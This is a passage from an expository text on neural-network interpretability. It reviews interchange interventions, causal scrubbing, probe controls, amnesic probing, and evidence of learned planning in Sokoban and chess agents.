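### Scaling up to Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model not trained specially for their task. They prompted it to answer yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices and no otherwise. Alpaca got about 85% of the answers right.

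At this size, trying every possible k is impractical, so the researchers made the number of dimensions part of what gradient descent adjusts. For each variable j, the search learns two boundaries bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁ and swaps the rotated coordinates that lie between them. At first these boundaries are soft, and coordinate k takes on the source's value in proportion to the weight

sigmoid((k − bⱼ)/β) × sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − k)/β)

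where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As the search lowers β, the weights approach 0 or 1, and the evaluation uses only full swaps. Successful searches needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions for each variable.

The four reference models tested all solve the task. Each model's score is its best over the layers and token positions tried, and the baselines come from random rotations.

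| What the swapped variable records | Best IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both prices together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two reference models do about as well as Alpaca's own accuracy allows, while the other two are much closer to their baselines. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the two prices. Since the first two models both pass, the table does not show which of them describes Alpaca better.

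The most persuasive results come from changing the prompt after the search. Wu and colleagues fitted a rotation with the prices 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the first prices and 0.95 with the new ones. It was still 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A rotation that only pushed Alpaca towards particular words should have failed when the answer words changed.

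As a control, they also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The search reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the score for always giving the most common answer, but the IIA dropped to 0 whenever they changed the prompt in these ways. Very large networks may contain many accidental directions that gradient descent can exploit, so tests on new prompts seem essential.

According to Wu and colleagues, a perfect IIA on all swaps would show that the reference model correctly describes the network's causal structure, though other models might too. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the network might encode the variable nonlinearly or follow an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

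Alpaca dates from 2023 and the task is very simple, so these results demonstrate the method more than they describe current systems. Researchers have since applied the same causal logic to tasks closer to the coin example. In 2026, for instance, Balcells and colleagues replaced beliefs inside open language models. They took their directions from a linear probe instead of training a rotation on the reference model's outputs after a swap. This is a harder test of the hypothesis, because the directions were not fitted to change the output correctly.

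### Resampling what should not matter

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and checks that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. In this method, the researcher instead makes many changes that should preserve the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether they do.

The hypothesis specifies which parts of the network matter for the behaviour and what each of them computes. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, the researcher replaces its activations with those from a randomly chosen input. If a part supposedly computes some variable, the replacement activations must come from an input on which the variable has the same value as on the original input. The researcher works backwards from the output towards the inputs. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes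 the procedure as intervening on every connection in the network, including those in the hypothesised circuit.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the unread-count machine's predictions depend on the number of heads in the transcript, but not on their order or on the register. After heads, tails, heads, the researcher can change the transcript to tails, heads, heads and replace the register's value with its value from any other run. The prediction remains 3/5. Such replacements don't change the prediction for any other sequence either, so the hypothesis passes.

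Now suppose someone claims that the machine reads the register and ignores the transcript. Scrubbing then keeps the register at 2 but replaces the transcript with one from a random run of three flips. If the coins' biases follow the uniform prior, all four possible head counts are equally likely. The machine will predict 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 equally often, which refutes the claim, because a machine that read only the register would always predict 3/5.

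Causal scrubbing is good at detecting when a hypothesis leaves out something the network uses, but much less good at detecting when it includes too much. Suppose the hypothesis is that every entry of the transcript matters in its exact position. The researcher then has no other transcripts to substitute, so scrubbing trivially leaves the behaviour unchanged, even though the order of the flips doesn't affect any prediction. Interchange interventions can detect this mistake, because changing the order while keeping the number of heads fixed would not change the output.

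### Extra stored information

The transcript machine passes the interchange test for the head count on every pair, although it stores far more than the count. Even the strange state (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) shows that the middle flip differed from the other two. The simulation standard counts this extra information against the machine, but causal abstraction does not.

The definition allows surplus information in two ways. First, an alignment doesn't have to match every activation with a variable. *Causal Abstraction* describes the unmatched activations as "forgotten". In the transcript machine, these unmatched activations are the two directions at right angles to the sum, which record the order of the flips. Second, the alignment map can translate many different network states into the same value. Without this tolerance, the definition would be of little use, because any real network has far more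 variables than an algorithm a person could read.

It also means that a perfect IIA does not show that the network has reduced its inputs to the reference model's variable. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by searching for smaller parts inside the dimensions they had already found. In the BERT network, the dimensions matched to "the first word entails the second" contained separate representations of the two words, and swapping these representations gave an IIA of up to 0.98. The network could have been carrying both words forward and computing their relation later. In the equality network, the same search for the identity of the first object gave an IIA of only 0.51, about the level of guessing. That network seems to keep the result of the comparison without the first object's identity.

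## Does readable information show that the network uses it?

In the 2021 language-inference study by Geiger and colleagues, probes could read the relation between the object phrases almost everywhere in BERT, but swapping activations had the right effect in only a few places. There are at least three reasons a probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the variable. The probe may have learned to compute the variable itself. The input may determine the variable so directly that almost any record of the input reveals it. Or the network may store the variable but never read it, as with the unread-count machine's register.

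### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. The probe sees ELMo's activations for a word and has to choose one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they made up a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help with these labels. The probe can only identify each word and memorise its label. They define

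selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicts random labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, mostly failed to raise the selectivity of nonlinear probes, which is their accuracy on real labels minus their accuracy on random ones.

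Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe had similar accuracy on ELMo's first layer (97.2%), its second layer (96.6%) and an untrained layer (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first and untrained layers rely on the identity of the word, which is harder to read from the second layer. A probe on the second layer would then have to get more of its accuracy from something closer to grammar.

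### When the input gives the variable away

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113. The task requires b but not b², which loses information about b. For example, 5 and 108 both square to 25 modulo 113, but they call for different answers. Linear and nonlinear probes still decoded b² from the trained network with 100% accuracy, and they did about as well throughout training. A causal test based on distributed alignment search never found b² affecting the output, but it did find a role for a², which grew during training.

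The probes succeed because the network gives each number its own vector, and a classifier can learn to map each vector to any label. Random labels for the 113 values of b would probably be just as easy to decode, so a control task should reveal the problem. The same problem in recurrent networks is called the reservoir effect.

Lepori and colleagues proposed testing the network's weights instead of its states, which comes closer to testing whether the network computes the variable. Their method, circuit probing, searches for a small set of neurons in one layer whose combined output falls into separate clusters for different values of the variable. It reached 54.9% accuracy for b², where chance was 50%. For a², it passed 90% well before the network began to answer new examples correctly.

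### When the network stores a variable it doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a property can still be read from a language inference network when it doesn't help with the task. In one experiment, they kept only the training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to tell entailment from contradiction. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in the past and present tense, and compared the results with those from networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

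For an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, the probe for tense was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after training only on past-tense sentences, which made tense useless for the task. Guessing would give 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties (tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is), making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by as much as 3 percentage points.

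Much of this information came from word vectors already trained on ordinary text. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, and it still depended little on whether tense was useful. To rule out information from pretrained vectors, the researchers also built a task from strings of letters, in which one string "entails" another if both start with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information.

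But a useless property can still be one that the network uses, since networks pick up irrelevant cues all the time. To check for use, the researcher has to interfere with the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting what a probe can read. They train a linear classifier to predict the property and then remove the direction it relies on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

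z′ = z − (w·z)w

Researchers repeat the deletion until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label. In the transcript machine, deleting the direction that holds the head count turns every three-flip state into one whose entries sum to 0. The machine then always predicts 1/5, which correctly indicates that it uses the count.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations per word, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions.

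| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction, before → after | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% → 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% → 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% → 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% → 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% → 94.2% | 93.8% |
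| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% → 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting that information didn't hurt BERT at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is very few for a correlation. The dependency result is weak evidence of use, because BERT can do very little after losing any 738 of its 768 directions. The result for coarse parts of speech is stronger evidence, because deleting as many random directions was nearly harmless.

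The phrase result also applies only to tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, deleting the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, more than random deletion did. Deletions from earlier layers showed that phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle of the network. So BERT probably uses them there, and the phrase information a probe detects in the last layer is mostly left over.

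### A known formula and a different route

In language, nobody can write down exactly which intermediate results a network ought to compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with an exact formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give that digit of N written in base B:

y = ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B

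The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For example, 160 in base 7 is 316. For D = 1, the second digit from the right, the steps give 7¹ = 7, 160/7 ≈ 22.86, ⌊22.86⌋ = 22, and 22 mod 7 = 1.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch on numbers N from 0 to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. The test examples paired numbers and bases that had never occurred together in training, and the networks got 99.83% of them right on average. They then fitted linear probes for each step of the formula, at each layer and token of the prompt.

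| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² | R² from N, B and D alone | Most that training improved on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | D token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% of the possible gain |
| N/Bᴰ, before or after rounding down | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The answer | second answer position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The last column compares probes on the trained networks with probes on the same networks before training. A value of 100% would mean that training raised R² to 1. The low figure for the quotient N/Bᴰ is a reason for caution, because the quotient was already quite readable in the untrained networks. Apart from this, the probes suggest a simple sequence in which the network computes the power and then the quotient at the D token, and passes the result to the positions where it writes the answer.

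To test the story, Darade and Thorat first stopped the answer positions from attending to the D token in some of the layers.

| Layers in which they blocked attention to the D token | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |
| all | 32.1% |

The answer positions evidently depend on what they get from the D token in the early layers, above all layer 1, and very little on what they get from it later. This doesn't fit well with the quotient being most accurately readable after layer 2. But the quotient was already quite readable before that, so blocking attention can't show what information the answer positions get from the D token.

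Swapping information between prompts can show that the network uses it. Darade and Thorat ran a second prompt, the donor, and recorded the keys and values of its D token. In a transformer, a token's keys determine how much attention it gets, and its values are the information that other positions receive from it. In every layer, they substituted the donor's keys and values for the originals at the answer positions' input from D, and left everything else unchanged. The donor differed from the original prompt in only one of N, B and D, and always had a different correct answer.

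Suppose the original input is 160 in base 7 with D = 1, and the donor is 200 in base 7 with D = 1. The donor's rounded quotient is 28 and its answer is 0. If the answer positions took the quotient from the D token, the swap should push the answer from 1 towards 0. In the experiment, swaps from donors with a different N or a different B never changed the answer. When the donor had a different D, the networks gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions use the D token to determine which digit to report. A probe can decode the quotient at that token with an R² of 0.96, but the quotient has no influence on the answer along this route.

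They also searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. About 20% of the candidate routes, counted layer by layer, gave 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D travel mostly separately and come together only at the answer positions.

Darade and Thorat note that they didn't analyze the computation at the answer positions, where the network might calculate a separate quotient and then reduce it modulo B. The study therefore refutes a claim about where the network runs the formula, but leaves open whether it runs the formula at all. The obvious next test would be an interchange intervention on the quotient at the answer positions. The unused quotient at the D token may be a by-product. Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the operations that the answer positions need may produce similar quantities at the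 D token.

### Better controls for probes

Darade and Thorat got the hypothesis they tested from probes, and they recommend keeping probes as a source of hypotheses. Researchers who rely on decoding have also improved on the original control tasks, which have been criticized.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble the real ones. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

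The coin machines show that whether a probe can learn random labels depends partly on the network. A probe with a big enough lookup table can learn random labels for all eight three-flip sequences from the transcript machine's state. No probe can do this with the counting machine, because sequences with the same number of heads leave it in the same state.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the network's states. This total is the bits needed to describe the probe plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A probe that memorises takes many bits to describe. For the transcript machine after 20 flips, a lookup table for the head count needs 1,048,576 entries, while a linear probe needs only 20 equal weights. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly recommends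 judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, since it is easy to do well on one by giving up the other.

A good control also has to account for shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

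The same control works for the coin. Shuffling the head counts among histories of equal length preserves the 33% of their variance that the number of flips explains and randomizes the rest. A linear probe on the averaging machine then beats the control by 0.60, while a probe on a clock only matches it.

These controls deal with probes that memorise and, largely, with inputs that reveal the variable. They can't detect the unread-count machine, because a probe for its register will pass any control.

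### When a used variable looks unused

Deleting a variable can also wrongly suggest that a network doesn't use it. For example, a machine could keep two copies of the head count and predict from the larger one. After heads, tails, heads, both copies are 2. Setting either copy to 0 leaves the prediction at 3/5, so a researcher who deletes them one at a time will conclude that the machine uses neither. Deleting both lowers the prediction to 1/5. Raising just one copy from 2 to 3 raises the prediction to 4/5, so substituting a different value can reveal a use that deletion misses.

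When one part of a language model is disabled, another part often compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer and found that another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for single attention heads across ordinary text, though the repair is noisy and incomplete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts how backup heads take over when researchers disable the main heads in a well-known circuit that a small language model uses to predict which name comes next in a sentence.

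Later layers can also restore deleted information. Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and then trained new probes on the layers after it. When BERT could see the word, the new probes did only 6 to 13 percentage points worse than usual. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, so the later layers may have rebuilt the deleted information from what remained.

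Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network keeps its accuracy after losing a property, it doesn't need that property. They are right, but a network may normally use a property it doesn't need.

Deleting information can also wrongly suggest that a network uses it. When Lepori and colleagues erased b² from their network with an amnesic probe, accuracy dropped even though the network doesn't use b². Erasing everything that predicts b² also erases most of b, which the network needs. Darade and Thorat's swaps are less prone to both problems because they gave the answer positions realistic values that contradicted the original prompt.

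Probes can also miss variables that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them didn't affect the answer.

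### How accurate are the interventions?

An experiment that edits a variable is informative only if the edit changes that variable fully and leaves others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues tested both conditions in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They gave BERT sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They used several methods to edit BERT's record of whether the subject is singular or plural, then checked the results with separately trained "validation probes".

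Let P̂ be the validation probe's distribution over singular and plural after the edit, and P* the distribution that a perfect edit would give. For edits that switch singular to plural or back,

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For edits that erase the property, P* gives each value 1/2, and the formula doubles δ so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

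Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, measures how little the edit changed the other noun's number. It is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's distributions for that noun before and after, divided by the largest possible distance. Reliability combines the two scores in a way that punishes a low value of either:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

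The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | switches the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | switches the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
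| INLP | erases the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the method behind amnesic probing. A completeness of 0.33 means that, after erasure, the validation probe still assigned a probability of about 83% to one value and 17% to the other, on average. AlterRep does far better, using the same linear classifiers to move the state across to the other value. Canby and colleagues think the problem is erasure itself, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and a probe may respond unpredictably to a state that no sentence could produce.

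The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. So if a linear edit to a middle layer has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. More reliable edits also tended to do more damage to BERT's choice of verb, which suggests that the reliability score measures something real.

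An edit may change a probe's output without changing what the network does. This is my main reservation, and it applies to any test that uses probes to judge edits.

 

Lepori and colleagues had this problem with an older method that edits states with a nonlinear probe. The edits changed the probe's reading but did not change the network's answers as intended. Training the validation probes on separate data, as Canby and colleagues did, reduces the risk. Their results come from one 2018 model and two yes-or-no properties, so the scores may not apply to other networks.

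### What would settle a particular case

To show that a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change the variable inside the network from one realistic value to another and get the output that the reference model predicts. The test has to use inputs that were not used to locate the variable. Separate probes should confirm that the edit changed the intended variable and no others.

If a network supposedly tracks a coin by counting heads and tails, the most informative edits to those counts leave its current prediction unchanged. For example, the ideal prediction is 1/2 both before any flip and after one head and one tail. A researcher can take the directions that supposedly hold the counts and copy their values from the second case into the first. The prediction should stay at 1/2, but if the next flip is heads, it should rise to 3/5 instead of 2/3. A network that passes this test is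 using its record of how much evidence it has seen, the part of the belief that Balcells and colleagues did not test in language models. For a planning agent, a researcher can similarly edit the plan that a probe finds and check whether the agent's moves change to match.

Showing that a network doesn't use a variable is harder. The researcher has to change every copy at once, because the remaining copies can hide the effect of changing only one. The researcher also needs proof that the edit can change the output. Darade and Thorat had this proof for the route they studied, since the same swap changed nearly every answer for D but did nothing for N and B. To extend their conclusion to the whole network, they would need to run the same kind of test inside the answer positions.

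## Planning and temporal-difference learning as reference models

Editing an agent's plan and watching its moves can show that the agent uses the plan, but not how the agent arrived at it. For example, if someone changes a line in a driver's written directions and the driver takes a different turn, the driver is using the directions. But the driver would respond the same way whether the directions came from an algorithm that compared thousands of routes or from a friend who always goes the same way.

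Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish representing a plan from running a search algorithm. A plan is a sequence of future actions. An agent causally represents its plan if a simple probe can predict those actions from the hidden state and changing the hidden state changes the actions as the probe predicts. A search algorithm generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Claiming that an agent runs a particular search algorithm is more specific than claiming that it searches.

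### Editing routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues (2019) introduced a recurrent network for such games, the DRC, whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. The version later researchers studied has three layers, with 32 channels each, and runs all of them three times before every move. It is trained model-free, which means it learns from reward without a built-in planner or a model of what its moves do. Yet it behaves as if it plans; for example, it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start.

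*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a DRC agent plans internally. Its reference model is a general planner that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Bush and colleagues trained two linear probes to make a prediction for each square of the board. One predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. Each takes as input only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, and has 160 parameters. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the hidden state. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

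The next step was to change the routes. If g is the hidden state at a square and wₖ is the probe's vector for answer k, the edit is

g′ = g + wₖ

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box a short or a long way to a target. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

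| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors came from untrained probes and had about the same length as the trained ones. Their success rates varied widely between the five probes tried, with standard deviations all above 32 percentage points for the agent's route. So some random edits diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

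These results are good evidence that the agent uses a plan, but the evidence that it uses a search algorithm is weaker. In the plotted examples, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and some routes change after they turn out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two parts meet, but they describe this analysis as qualitative. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation. Search would produce that improvement, but so would many other ways of gradually refining a plan.

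### The same architecture on harder levels

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes on another DRC agent, using difficult levels from a standard collection instead of specially designed ones. They edited the hidden state h by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future (F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) and how often an edit changed the agent's action accordingly.

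| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure for box moves uses a more lenient criterion. The researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. They added this measure because the agent often didn't follow edits that would have pushed a box into a hopeless position.

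Edits to the agent's route nearly always worked in the earlier table. The scores for agent moves may be lower here because the two studies edited different squares. Bush and colleagues edited squares all along the route, on levels where the agent had to walk some way before it could push anything. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the agent or box, so the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan. They suggest that some edits failed because the edited square conflicted with this plan.

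They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. The F1 of the probed box plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these detours, compared with 0.60 at matched times outside them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early detours disappeared. The agent apparently walks in circles to gain time for computing its plan.

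Like Bush and colleagues, they found good evidence of a plan in the same architecture, but they leaned the opposite way on search. They could not find a representation of how valuable each plan was. The time that the agent needed on a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the most valuable.

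### Tracing the planner in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the 2024 network. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all the channels and identified 59 "path channels" that store planned moves. For example, a box-right channel is active on squares from which a box will later move right. The other 37 channels hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

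The researchers checked this division by erasing the state a channel carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current observation. Erasing this state in all path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also tried erasing it in a random 37 path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

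Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, compared with best-case scores of 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes from 2024. They conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems right for the agent's moves but too strong for the boxes, where the difference is within the margins of error. Edits to the channels for the next action worked about 99% of the time, but these channels sit just before the output, so their high scores are weak evidence about planning.

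The weights show how the network builds a route. The network updates each square from the squares around it, using the same small grids of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board. Some kernels shift activity in a path channel by one square. If a box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the next square to the left.

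In an idealised corridor of seven squares, a box is on square 1 and its target is square 7. The full plan is to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network's input weights first activate the box-right channel at the box (square 1) and beside the target (square 6). One round of extension adds squares 2 and 5, and a second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Extending the route only from the box would take five rounds.

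Other kernels pass activity to the channel for a different direction, so that routes can turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight. Obstacles produce negative activity, and the extension kernels carry it back along a route, erasing the route's last few steps. Where routes conflict, channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within two steps. After the researchers removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active.

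If the kernels extend routes, strengthening them should help on larger boards, where routes are longer. The researchers tested this new prediction by multiplying the kernels' weights by 1.4, which enabled the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This result comes from a single level, but the researchers also found the same kinds of kernel and the same competition in four other trained networks.

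The mechanism may also explain why the agent's thinking time didn't track the work done by A*. A* examines positions one after another, so its work grows with the number of alternatives. The DRC extends routes everywhere on the board at once, so its time should depend more on their length. This fits the same group's 2024 finding that extra time helped most on levels with long solutions.

Whether the DRC performs search still depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. It holds competing partial routes and chooses between them, and the activity of a route reflects whether it reaches a target or runs into a wall. But this activity doesn't measure the route's length, although each step reduces the reward. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends connect sooner, and uneven weights can decide between tied routes. The 2025 results therefore support the claim that the agent constructs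 routes from both ends, but not the claim that it calculates the value of each whole plan and picks the best. Taufeeque and colleagues also present the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal optimisation. That conclusion requires accepting the activity in the path channels as a learned measure of value.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. The network learned partly by imitating the results of these searches, so it may have learned to look ahead itself or only to recognise the kinds of move that a search tends to favour. To find out which, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the external search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). Their reference model looks ahead along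 one line of play (a first move, the opponent's reply and a third move) and uses the third move to choose the first.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not, so that simple rules of thumb would probably not be enough to solve them. They then trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would land. The probe combines the activations of two squares at a time, because one of the network's attention heads does much the same. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

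To test whether the network uses this information, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They copied the activations of one square from this altered board into the run on the original board, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, replacing the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of 61 other squares in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55. (These exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square, which obviously matter.)

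One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular piece. They blocked information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would move there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move.

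These results support the claim that in some positions the network represents a future move and relies on it. They don't establish search, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines. Their interventions are also less specific than the Sokoban edits. They made the correct move less likely, but did not replace one planned third move with another and check whether the first move changed to match.

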